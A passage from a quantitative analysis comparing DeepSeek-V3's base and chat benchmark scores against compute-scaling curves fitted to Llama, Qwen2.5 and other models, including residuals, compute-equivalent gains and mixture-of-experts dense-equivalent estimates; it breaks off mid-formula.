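Llama 3.1 has three models, with logits of 0.695, 1.343 and 1.750. A single straight line would miss all three slightly, so the curve used here joins neighbouring points:

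- from 7.2 × 10^23 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, logit(score) = 0.695 + 0.688 (log₁₀C − 23.857)
- from 6.3 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, logit(score) = 1.343 + 0.522 (log₁₀C − 24.799)

DeepSeek-V3's compute falls within the first of these ranges. It is about four times that of Llama 2 70B, so predicting its scores from the Llama 2 curve requires extrapolation.

The slopes differ a lot. Ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 68.9% to 85.6% on the Llama 2 slope but only to 78.9% on the upper Llama 3.1 slope. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in their general capability measure, which rose by 0.20 per unit of the natural logarithm of compute for Llama 2 and by 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They couldn't explain the lower value and trusted it less than the others.

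Both curves pass exactly through the points they were fitted to, so they can be tested only on other models. The next table shows the Llama 2 curve extended to the three Llama 3.1 models, under different assumptions about the floor and the ceiling.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 66.7% | 79.3% | 85.2% |
| Floor 0, ceiling 100% | 67.5% | 84.0% | 91.9% |
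| Floor 25%, ceiling 100% | 67.3% | 86.5% | 94.6% |
| Floor 25%, ceiling 94% | 67.3% | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The simplest form misses by 4.1 points on average, slightly more than the 3.6 points for the form with a 25% floor and a 94% ceiling. Ignoring the floor makes the curve too shallow and ignoring the ceiling makes it rise too high, but these errors roughly cancel over this range. None of the forms predicts the larger models well. On the simplest curve, the residual (the measured score minus the predicted one) is −4.7 points for the 70B model and −6.7 for the 405B. Oddly, the newer models fall below a curve fitted to older ones, so the Llama 2 curve predicts a higher score for DeepSeek-V3 than the Llama 3.1 curve does.

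Predictions within the Llama 3.1 family are much more accurate. A line between the 8B and 405B models gives 78.1% for the 70B, which is 1.2 points too low. A line through the 8B and 70B models, extended to the 405B, gives 86.8%, which is 1.6 points too high. These errors are similar to those in the model-ladder study, whose models also had much in common besides the benchmark.

### Nine models from six developers

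DeepSeek-V3 isn't a Meta model, so a fairer estimate of the likely error requires predicting one company's model from other companies' models. The set below comes from Ruan and colleagues' table of base models. It contains the largest model in each general-purpose (not code-specialised) family, if that model came out in 2023 or later and its training compute is known and at least 10^23 FLOP. The last column gives each model's score as predicted by the simplest curve fitted to the other eight.

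| Base model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | Predicted from the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B | MosaicML | June 2023 | 1.8 × 10^23 | 48.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 7B | Google | February 2024 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 66.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama 65B | Meta | February 2023 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 63.9% | 67.8% |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | 6.1 × 10^23 | 76.4% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta | July 2023 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 69.8% | 69.8% |
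| Qwen-72B | Alibaba | November 2023 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 77.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Alibaba | February 2024 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 77.2% | 71.5% |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 69.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 79.2% | 80.7% |

An ordinary least-squares fit to all nine gives

logit(score) = 0.885 + 0.631 (log₁₀C − 24)

The average miss in the last column is 6.8 points. Guessing each model's score as the mean of the other eight, ignoring compute, would have missed by 7.8 points on average. Knowing the compute therefore improved the guess by only a point, even though compute varied 35-fold across the models. Neither average is precise, because there are only nine models and MPT-30B alone accounts for a large part of the error.

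Falcon-180B is the most useful case, because its training compute was only slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3's. It scored 11 points below the predictions from both the other eight models and the Llama 2 curve. It did no better than Llama 2 70B, which used less than a quarter as much compute. Yi-34B scored nearly 10 points higher than predicted. So before DeepSeek-V3 existed, models had already scored about 10 points above and below the curve.

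A pooled fit also has a bias that a fit within one family avoids. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so the pooled slope includes the effect of both. On their capability scale, Ho and colleagues found an average slope of 0.17 within Meta's three families, but 0.22 when they pooled all models with known compute. The steeper slope overstates how much compute contributes to large models' capability. Whether the pooled fit predicts too high or too low a score at DeepSeek-V3's compute depends on the dates and sizes of the models in the set.

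### Small models trained on very many tokens

A curve based on training compute alone doesn't account for how a developer divides that compute between parameters and tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,875 tokens per parameter, far more than the ratio that minimizes loss for its training compute. This overtraining made the model cheaper to run than a larger one that would have reached a lower loss with the same training compute.

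The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough idea of the waste. With their constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), the penalties for Llama 3.1 8B are

406.4 / (8 × 10^9)^0.34 + 410.7 / (15 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.175 + 0.084 = 0.259

The best division of the same compute would be about 36 billion parameters and 3.4 trillion tokens (94 tokens per parameter), with a total penalty of 0.233. An optimally balanced run would reach a penalty of 0.259 with 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what Meta used. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 70B wasted almost no compute, and the 405B, which was slightly too large for its data, wasted about 12%.

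If we replace each model's compute with this balanced equivalent, the slopes of the Llama 3.1 curve change from 0.69 and 0.52 to 0.53 and 0.55. The bend in the curve disappears, so overtraining of the smallest model probably caused it. The correction also raises the lower end of the curve, where a balanced model with the compute of Llama 3.1 8B should score about 70% instead of 66.7%. These figures are approximate because the constants come from another company's data and describe loss, not MMLU. The correction widens the gap between the slopes of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so it doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 has the lower slope.

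An overtrained small model pulls down the left end of a fitted curve and makes it steeper. The curve then predicts scores that are too low for balanced models near that end and too high for models much larger than any in the set. Scores from other developers are consistent with this. In the collection by Ruan and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B, trained on 125 tokens per parameter with almost the same compute as Llama 3 8B, scored 74.3%, while Llama 3 8B scored 66.5%. Differences in data could also explain some of that gap.

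The effect may be stronger for MMLU than for some other benchmarks. In the Sloth analysis, MMLU depended heavily on a "reasoning" skill that improved mainly with the number of parameters and only slightly with the number of tokens, while benchmarks of common-sense knowledge responded strongly to both. Separating s from t, as Sloth does, is a cleaner remedy, but it needs more models than a two- or three-point curve has. It also requires deciding which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter. Since the rule of thumb is about 20, the model looks heavily overtrained if we count active parameters but almost balanced if we count all of them.

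## Predicted and measured scores compared

At DeepSeek-V3's training compute, the Llama 2 curve predicts an MMLU score of 79.9% and the Llama 3.1 curve predicts 75.9%. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the base model's score as 87.1%, so the predictions are 7.2 and 11.2 points too low.

### The MMLU predictions step by step

The curves take the logarithm of compute as their input. DeepSeek-V3's compute, before rounding, is 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, and log₁₀C is 24.517.

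On the Llama 2 curve,

logit(score) = 0.795 + 0.984 × (24.517 − 23.924) = 1.379

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.379)) = 79.9%

On the lower part of the Llama 3.1 curve,

logit(score) = 0.695 + 0.688 × (24.517 − 23.857) = 1.149

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.149)) = 75.9%

Reasonable changes to the curves don't remove the gap. The Llama 2 curve uses only the smallest and largest models, but *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) also reports scores of 54.8% for a 13B model and 62.6% for a 34B one. Fitting all four moves the curve's prediction by less than a tenth of a point. Adding a 25% floor for guessing raises the prediction to 81.8%, or to 80.5% if a 94% ceiling is added too. Correcting the Llama 3.1 curve for the overtraining of its smallest model raises that curve's prediction to about 77%. The pooled fit to nine models from six developers gives 77.1%.

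Using a different model family for the prediction changes the residual more. Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, three months before DeepSeek-V3. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes seven dense base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and a pretraining dataset of 18 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the 14B model used 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 79.7% on MMLU. The 32B model used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3, and scored 83.3%. A line through the logits of these two scores predicts 83.1% at DeepSeek-V3's compute, leaving a residual of only 4.0 points.

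### From points to multiples of compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more compute a reference curve would need to reach the measured score. To find it, we run the calculation backwards from 87.1%, which has a logit of 1.910. On the Llama 2 curve,

log₁₀C = 23.924 + (1.910 − 0.795) / 0.984 = 25.057

That is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3.5 times what DeepSeek-V3 used. The Llama 3.1 curve has to go beyond its largest model, because Llama 3.1 405B scored only 85.2%:

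log₁₀C = 24.799 + (1.910 − 1.343) / 0.522 = 25.885

This comes to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 23 times DeepSeek-V3's compute.

| Reference set | Predicted MMLU score | Residual (points) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9% | +11.2 | 23 times |
| Nine models from six developers | 77.1% | +10.0 | 13 times |
| Llama 2 | 79.9% | +7.2 | 3.5 times |
| Qwen2.5 | 83.1% | +4.0 | 3.3 times |

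The residuals on the two Llama curves differ by a factor of about 1.6, but the multiples differ by a factor of nearly seven. This is partly because the Llama 3.1 curve is flatter, so each additional point takes more compute. The curve is very flat near the top, where going from 85.2% to 87.1% would take twice the compute of the 405B model. The multiple also grows exponentially with the residual, because the curves use the logarithm of compute.

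Small measurement errors therefore change the multiple a lot. If DeepSeek-V3 had scored one point lower, the multiple would fall from 3.5 to 2.8 on the Llama 2 curve and from 23 to 16 on the Llama 3.1 curve. An error of about that size is plausible, since DeepSeek measured 84.4% for the 405B model and Meta measured 85.2%. Ho and colleagues also got very different results from the two slopes when they estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Their estimate was fourfold per year with the Llama 2 slope and twentyfold per year with the Llama 3.1 slope.

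Only a factor of two in the figure of 23 comes from extending the curve beyond Llama 3.1 405B. That model used 11.5 times DeepSeek-V3's compute and scored lower, so any rising curve through it gives a multiple above 11.5.

The Llama 2 figure looks more modest but has weaker support. It depends on a curve extended to 14 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, where the curve is known to be too optimistic. The curve predicts that a model should reach the 405B's score with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of what Meta used. DeepSeek-V3 still scored higher than the curve predicts for its compute, although Meta's next generation fell well short of the curve.

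### Whether the residuals are unusual

The two Llama curves supply no error range of their own, but the errors of earlier forecasts can stand in for one.

The 7.2-point residual on the Llama 2 curve is close to the average miss of 6.8 points in the test on nine pooled models. The 10.0-point residual on the pooled fit is slightly above the largest upward miss in that test, which was 9.8 points for Yi-34B.

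Points understate the difference between those two models, though, because gaining ten points is harder at 77% than at 67%. In logits, DeepSeek-V3 was 0.70 above the pooled fit and Yi-34B was 0.49 above its prediction. The typical miss (the root mean square of the nine) was 0.40, so DeepSeek-V3's was about 1.7 times as large. If misses followed a bell curve, roughly one model in twelve would be that far off in either direction, which would make a miss of this size uncommon but not extreme. Nine models are too few to establish the shape of the distribution.

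Forecasts within one model family are typically off by 1 to 4 points, so an 11-point miss would be well outside that range. The comparison applies only to a forecaster who has seen an earlier model from the same developer.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 21 billion active parameters and 8.1 trillion tokens. At that compute, the Llama 2 curve predicts an MMLU score of 70.7% and the Llama 3.1 curve predicts 69.0%. DeepSeek-V2 scored 78.4%, which is 7.7 points above the Llama 2 prediction and 9.4 points above the Llama 3.1 prediction.

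If a forecaster had assumed that DeepSeek's next model would keep the same advantage in logits, the prediction for DeepSeek-V3 would have risen to 85.7% on the Llama 2 curve and 83.7% on the Llama 3.1 curve. The residuals would have shrunk to 1.4 and 3.4 points, about what one expects within a model family. Most of the MMLU residual was therefore predictable seven months before DeepSeek-V3 came out.

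### Four base models in one set-up

The predictions above combine scores from different companies' tests. DeepSeek avoided that problem in its technical report by running four base models through the same internal software. The table shows some of the results and adds each model's training compute.

| | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
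| MMLU | 78.4% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 51.4% | 64.4% | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| MATH | 43.4% | 61.6% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| HumanEval | 43.3% | 65.2% | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| LiveCodeBench-Base (programming) | 11.6% | 19.4% | 12.9% | 15.5% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 80.0% | 82.9% | 71.9% | 82.7% |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 52.6% | 51.3% | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| Pile text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.606 | 0.548 | 0.638 | 0.542 |

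Among the three newest models, the ranking on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MATH is the reverse of the ranking by compute. Qwen2.5 72B also scored above the Llama 3.1 curve, which predicts 80.1% on MMLU at its compute. It exceeded that prediction by 4.9 points in DeepSeek's measurement and by 6.0 points in Alibaba's own, which was 86.1%. DeepSeek-V3 was further above the curve than Qwen2.5 72B.

Compute looks like a better predictor of the scores lower in the table. Llama 3.1 405B leads clearly on reading comprehension, is slightly ahead on some common-sense tests, and roughly ties with DeepSeek-V3 on factual recall. DeepSeek-V3's large advantages are in exams, mathematics and programming.

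The last row gives the loss on text from the Pile, a large public collection. It is measured per byte instead of per token so that models from different companies can be compared. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implies that DeepSeek-V3's loss should be about 13% higher than Llama 3.1 405B's, but it is only 1% higher, so the model's exceptional efficiency extends beyond exam questions.

Qwen2.5 72B's loss is 18% higher than Llama's, compared with the roughly 8% that the same law would suggest, yet it scores higher on MMLU. It also predicts the Pile less well than DeepSeek-V2 but scores 6.6 points higher on MMLU. How closely each company's training data resembled the Pile probably affects this row, but the mismatch is still a reason not to judge a model's general efficiency from MMLU alone.

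Using the same set-up for every model can still favour some over others. DeepSeek scored models on MMLU-Pro by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, without letting them reason first. Llama 3.1 405B scored 52.8% this way, hardly more than DeepSeek-V2, which used 1/37 of the training compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 report lists 61.6% for the same Llama model (probably Meta's own figure, since many of the model's other scores are missing from the table).

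DeepSeek-V3's MMLU-Pro score fell instead, from 64.4% in DeepSeek's table to 59.8% when Alibaba later tested the base model with step-by-step reasoning for the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 leads the Llama model by 11.6 points in DeepSeek's table but trails it by 1.8 points in Alibaba's published figures.

MATH shows a similar problem. DeepSeek measured 54.4% for Qwen2.5 72B and Alibaba measured 62.1%, while *K2-V2* (2025), a paper about another open model, lists 58.5%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 61.6% in DeepSeek's test and 62.6% in Alibaba's, so its lead over Qwen2.5 72B falls from 7.2 points to 0.5. DeepSeek's prompts may have suited Qwen badly, or Alibaba may have tuned its prompts to its own models.

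### Predictions for other benchmarks

Predicting DeepSeek-V3's score on another benchmark requires scores from earlier models tested in the same way. Alibaba's two reports make this possible. They give identical scores for Qwen2.5 32B and 72B on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, which suggests that the testing method stayed the same. The earlier report also covers Llama 3 8B and 70B.

For programming, Alibaba tested DeepSeek-V3 on EvalPlus, an average of four scores: HumanEval, MBPP (a second set of short Python tasks), and a version of each with stricter checks. The earlier report lists the four scores separately, so we can calculate the average for the reference models. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average is 66.1%, compared with the 65.9% that Alibaba published later.

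Each prediction below comes from the simplest curve, drawn between the two models in a family whose training compute is closest to DeepSeek-V3's. The pairs are Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 14B and 32B.

| Base-model benchmark | DeepSeek-V3, measured by Alibaba | Predicted from Llama 3 | Residual | Predicted from Qwen2.5 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.2% | 76.1% | +11.1 | 83.1% | +4.1 |
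| MMLU-Pro | 59.8% | 47.5% | +12.3 | 54.9% | +4.9 |
| GPQA | 41.9% | 32.9% | +9.0 | 47.0% | −5.1 |
| MATH | 62.6% | 35.0% | +27.6 | 57.6% | +5.0 |
| EvalPlus | 63.8% | 50.4% | +13.4 | 65.4% | −1.6 |

DeepSeek-V3 scores far above the predictions based on Llama 3 on every benchmark, and the gap is especially large on MATH. The residuals from the predictions based on Qwen2.5 are at most about 5 points and average 1.5 points, and two of them are negative. A forecaster who happened to use Qwen2.5 would have predicted DeepSeek-V3's base scores fairly well.

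Alibaba competes with DeepSeek and chose the tests, so these numbers may make Qwen2.5 look better than it is. But Alibaba's MMLU score for DeepSeek-V3 is 0.1 points higher than DeepSeek's own, so Alibaba probably didn't rig that test against DeepSeek-V3.

The GPQA row is the least reliable. Nearly all the scores in Alibaba's later report are whole multiples of 1/198, which suggests that it used the 198-question Diamond set. With so few questions, a score near 42% has a standard error of 3.5 points from chance alone. Qwen2.5 14B, 32B and 72B scored 32.8%, 48.0% and 45.9%, so the curve rises by 15 points and then falls. Scores also depend on the evaluation method, as *K2-V2* reports only 34.9% for the 72B model on GPQA Diamond. A curve through these scores can't support a conclusion about a 5-point residual.

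Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Plus, available only through the company's cloud service, is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, the same number as DeepSeek-V3. In Alibaba's tests it scored 85.0% on MMLU, 63.5% on MMLU-Pro, 41.9% on GPQA, 62.8% on MATH and 61.4% on EvalPlus. If it was trained on the same 18 trillion tokens as the dense Qwen2.5 models, its training compute was about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba and DeepSeek would then have reached nearly the same scores with nearly the same compute at about the same time.

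### Chat scores

Most people who were surprised by DeepSeek-V3 had used or read about the chat model. We have to predict its scores separately, using other chat models. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's reports give identical scores for the Llama 3.1 405B chat model on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, so we can reasonably combine the two sources.

| Chat-model benchmark | DeepSeek-V3, measured by DeepSeek | Predicted from Llama 3.1 | Residual | Predicted from Qwen2.5 | Residual |
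|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 61.2% | +14.7 | 68.7% | +7.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 42.4% | +16.7 | 49.3% | +9.8 |
| MATH | 90.2% | 63.4% | +26.8 | 82.9% | +7.3 |

DeepSeek's MATH score is for MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems, while the predictions are for the full benchmark. This probably makes little difference, since the Llama 3.1 405B chat model scored 73.8% on both.

The residuals against Qwen2.5 are all larger than those for the base models, and the GPQA residual changes sign. Post-training evidently widened the gap, and a forecast from pretraining compute can't account for that effect.

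On the Llama 3.1 curve, matching the DeepSeek-V3 chat model's MMLU-Pro score would take about 24 times DeepSeek-V3's training compute, almost the same multiple as for the base model on MMLU. The same calculation for GPQA Diamond gives about 300 times. The Llama 3.1 chat models gained only 4.4 points on that benchmark between 70B and 405B, so the curve is nearly flat, and extending it by another 8 points gives an implausibly large amount of compute. The multiple for GPQA Diamond is therefore not meaningful, though the 16.7-point residual still is.

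DeepSeek tested programming with a version of the HumanEval tasks in eight languages. DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.6%, Qwen2.5 72B 77.3% and Llama 3.1 405B 77.2%. DeepSeek didn't publish scores for smaller Llama or Qwen models on this version, so there is no curve to compare these scores with.

### What outside testers found

Independent tests of the chat model mostly support DeepSeek's figures, although their scores are a little lower. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3*, a page in its model database, lists 57% on GPQA Diamond, compared with DeepSeek's 59.1%, and 48% on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test, compared with 49.6%. The largest difference is on the mathematics test MATH-500, where The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 85%, five points below DeepSeek's score. Using this score would cut the mathematics residual to about 2 points against Qwen2.5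 but leave it above 20 against Llama 3.1.

High scores could also come from test questions that appeared in the training data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this for GPQA in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). It had OpenAI's o1 paraphrase the Diamond questions and obtained 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never published. A model that had memorised the public questions should do worse on both sets. DeepSeek-V3 did about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished questions. Eighteen questions are too few to measure ability precisely, but the paraphrase test alone makes it unlikely that memorisation explains a residual of about 15 points.

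METR also tested the model as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts about half an hour, which put it level with the best models of mid-2024. On a set of AI research tasks, it did only about as well as Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. These results don't yield a residual because the comparison models' compute isn't public.

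For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's tests allow a prediction that doesn't depend on any developer's figures. Denain, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, finds that scores rise by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI measured 45% for the Llama 3.1 70B chat model and 51% for the 405B. Working down from those scores at that rate gives 42% and 38% at DeepSeek-V3's compute. The measured 57% is 15 to 19 points higher, similar to the residual from DeepSeek's own figure. Starting from DeepSeek-V2's 42% and working up gives 48%, which again reduces the residual, to 9 points. (Denain's trend includes models released after DeepSeek-V3, so a forecaster in December 2024 would not have had exactly this slope.)

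No published study appears to report a residual for DeepSeek-V3 itself, but the Epoch Capabilities Index shows its overall position relative to other models. DeepSeek-V3 scores 132 on the index, compared with 133 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 141 for o1 and 121 for DeepSeek-V2. At its release, it ranked fifth of the 87 models Epoch AI was tracking. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively. That could inflate DeepSeek-V3's position relative to Claude or o1, but it matters less for a comparison with Llama and Qwen2.5, which are also open-weight.

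The slopes that Ho and colleagues estimated allow a rough calculation of the residual on the index. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, and these 20 points equal about 0.84 units on Ho and colleagues' original scale. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.2 times the compute of DeepSeek-V2. With the average slope, that should add about 5 points, which gives a predicted score of 126. The slopes of individual Llama families give predictions from 124 to 127. DeepSeek-V3's measured score is about 6 points above the central prediction, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 5, with a range from 3 to 15. DeepSeek-V2's earlier advantage accounts for most of the residual on MMLU, but on the broader index the extra compute accounts for less than half of the 11-point rise from DeepSeek-V2 to DeepSeek-V3.

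## Counting active, total or equivalent parameters

The predictions so far used DeepSeek-V3's active parameters. Counting all 671 billion parameters raises its compute from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This overstates the compute used in training, but it might still predict scores better. All the reference models are dense, so changing the count shifts DeepSeek-V3 along the compute axis without changing the curves.

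### The MMLU prediction under each count

The logarithm of 6.0 × 10^25 is 25.775. That lies slightly beyond Llama 3.1 405B, so the upper part of the Llama 3.1 curve needs a short extension:

logit(score) = 1.343 + 0.522 × (25.775 − 24.799) = 1.852, or 86.4%

On the Llama 2 curve,

logit(score) = 0.795 + 0.984 × (25.775 − 23.924) = 2.616, or 93.2%

DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.1%, which is 0.7 points above one curve and 6.1 points below the other, the Llama 2 curve. The shortfall is weak evidence that the model underperformed, because the Llama 2 curve is extrapolated to 71 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. Llama 3.1 405B also fell below that curve, by 6.7 points. When compute is counted by total parameters, DeepSeek-V3 looks like an ordinary dense model of the Llama 3.1 generation.

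A middle option is the dense-equivalent size, meaning the size of a dense model that would perform as well after training on the same tokens. A popular rule of thumb takes the geometric mean of the active and total counts:

√(37 × 671) ≈ 158 billion parameters

With 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4.3 times the figure based on active parameters. The table shows the results for all four reference sets. Its last column lists the dense-equivalent size that would make each residual zero, calculated from the compute-equivalent gain. For Qwen2.5, the curve continues through the 72B model, which Alibaba measured at 86.1%.

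| Reference set | Residual, active count | Geometric mean: prediction (residual) | Total count: prediction (residual) | Size that removes the residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | +11.2 | 82.1% (+5.0) | 86.4% (+0.7) | 860 billion |
| Nine models from six developers | +10.0 | 83.3% (+3.8) | 88.1% (−1.0) | 470 billion |
| Llama 2 | +7.2 | 88.1% (−1.0) | 93.2% (−6.1) | 130 billion |
| Qwen2.5 | +4.0 | 87.9% (−0.8) | 91.4% (−4.3) | 120 billion |

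Changing how parameters are counted can shrink, remove or reverse the gap between predicted and actual scores, depending on the reference set. The geometric mean and the total count give about equally accurate predictions on average, with typical residuals near 3 points.

Picking whichever count gives the smallest residual would be a mistake, because it would assume that DeepSeek-V3's only advantage over the reference models is sparsity (using only a small share of the parameters for each token). A fair choice of count needs evidence other than the residuals.

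### How well the geometric-mean rule is supported

The rule seems to be folklore. Online calculators give only the formula, and no derivation appears to have been published. The rule places the dense-equivalent size halfway between the active and total parameter counts on a logarithmic scale, so quadrupling the total while keeping the active count fixed doubles the equivalent size.

*Towards Greater Leverage*, by Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes two comparisons that allow a rough check of the rule. DeepSeekMoE, an early DeepSeek model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. The rule gives 6.7 billion, which is close. Ling-mini-beta, which the same researchers trained at Ant Group, has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion, but the rule gives only 3.9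 billion.

So the rule gives the right order of magnitude in both cases, but its estimate is a third too low in one of them. Both models are also far smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and the benefit of extra experts may change with scale.

### What extra experts gain at fixed compute

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of sparsity by training dense and sparse models on the same data and measuring their loss. Most also fit a formula that can be solved for the dense model with the same loss as a given sparse model. All the figures for DeepSeek-V3 below are extrapolations far beyond the models in these experiments.

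Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and fitted

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

where L is the loss, N the number of active parameters and Ê the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when there are very many. The fitted c is positive, which means that experts help less as the model grows. For the best of three routing methods, the benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters.

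Solving the formula for the size of a dense model with equal loss gives what Clark and colleagues call the effective parameter count. It grows roughly as a power of the number of experts, with an exponent of about 0.6 for a model with 5 million active parameters but only 0.16 for one with 37 billion. The geometric-mean rule corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 at every size. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives between 53 and 62 billion parameters, only about 1.6 times the active count, depending on how one converts its many small experts into the large ones in the study.

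Every model in that study saw 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argue that this undertrains the larger models and makes experts look less useful than they are. They ran over 100 experiments with 16 to 130 billion tokens, and also split the experts into smaller ones. Their formula is

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

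where N is now the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens and G the granularity, or how many small experts replace one of normal size. The formula implies a large and growing benefit. A sparse model trained with 10^20 FLOP would match a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and beyond 10^25 FLOP the factor would exceed 40.

DeepSeek-V3's training budget is just under 10^25, but a factor near 40 doesn't apply to the model. Krajewski and colleagues gave every sparse model 64 times as many expert parameters as it used on a token, while the ratio in DeepSeek-V3's sparse layers is about 29 (257 experts, of which nine are active). Tian and colleagues also suspect that using the same training settings at every scale distorted the comparison.

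*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) describes experiments with budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP in which up to 98% of the experts were inactive for any given token. At each budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, as long as their total size could grow. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five budgets after fitting a similar formula to new runs.

The formula from *Parameters vs FLOPs* shows how badly extrapolation can go wrong:

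L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is the total number of parameters and S is the share of experts that are inactive. The fitted λ is negative, so the third term falls as the model becomes sparser, regardless of its size. With DeepSeek-V3's figures, the formula gives a dense-equivalent size of about 2 trillion parameters, three times as many as the model stores. Even in the original experiments, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it but only 68% among the 98%-sparse models held back for testing.

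A mixture-of-experts model seems unlikely to match a dense model larger than its own total parameter count, since a dense model with the same total uses all its parameters on every token. Krajewski and colleagues assume this limit in their formula. *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) describes the limit as an intuition and tests it with equal total parameters, compute and data.

#### A worked estimate from a joint law

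Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one formula to over 280 dense and sparse models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of experts it reduces to the familiar form of a size penalty, a data penalty and a floor of 1.364. DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 29 is close to their 32-expert case, which gives these penalties for 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

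16.54 × (3.7 × 10^10)^−0.1557 + 234.7 × (1.48 × 10^13)^−0.2652 ≈ 0.374 + 0.075 ≈ 0.450

A dense model trained on the same tokens has a data penalty of 0.139, so its size N must satisfy

30.36 × N^−0.1817 + 0.139 = 0.450

The solution is about 90 billion parameters, or 2.4 times DeepSeek-V3's active count.

The sparse model's whole advantage lies in the data penalty, as if the experts let the model learn more from the same text. Its size penalty is 0.374, slightly higher than the 0.365 for a dense model with 37 billion parameters. This fits another of the study's findings, that for a fixed budget the best sparse model has fewer active parameters and trains on more tokens than the best dense one. At 10^22 FLOP, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens.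 The advantage may also depend on having enough fresh text. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same data.

The estimate of 90 billion is probably too low, because Ludziejewski and colleagues used only full-size experts and expect smaller ones like DeepSeek's to work better. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond their experiments, since DeepSeek-V3 has 14 times as many active parameters as their largest model and was trained on 185 times as many tokens as their longest run. Its ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter is close to 414, which they regard as outside the range of their data.

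#### Whether the gain grows with compute

Tian and colleagues fitted the gain itself. Their efficiency leverage is the compute a dense model needs divided by the compute a sparse model needs for the same loss. With equal data, it is about the same as the ratio of the dense-equivalent size to the active size. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the leverage depends mainly on the activation ratio A, the share of experts active on each token. With their coefficients, the formula is approximately

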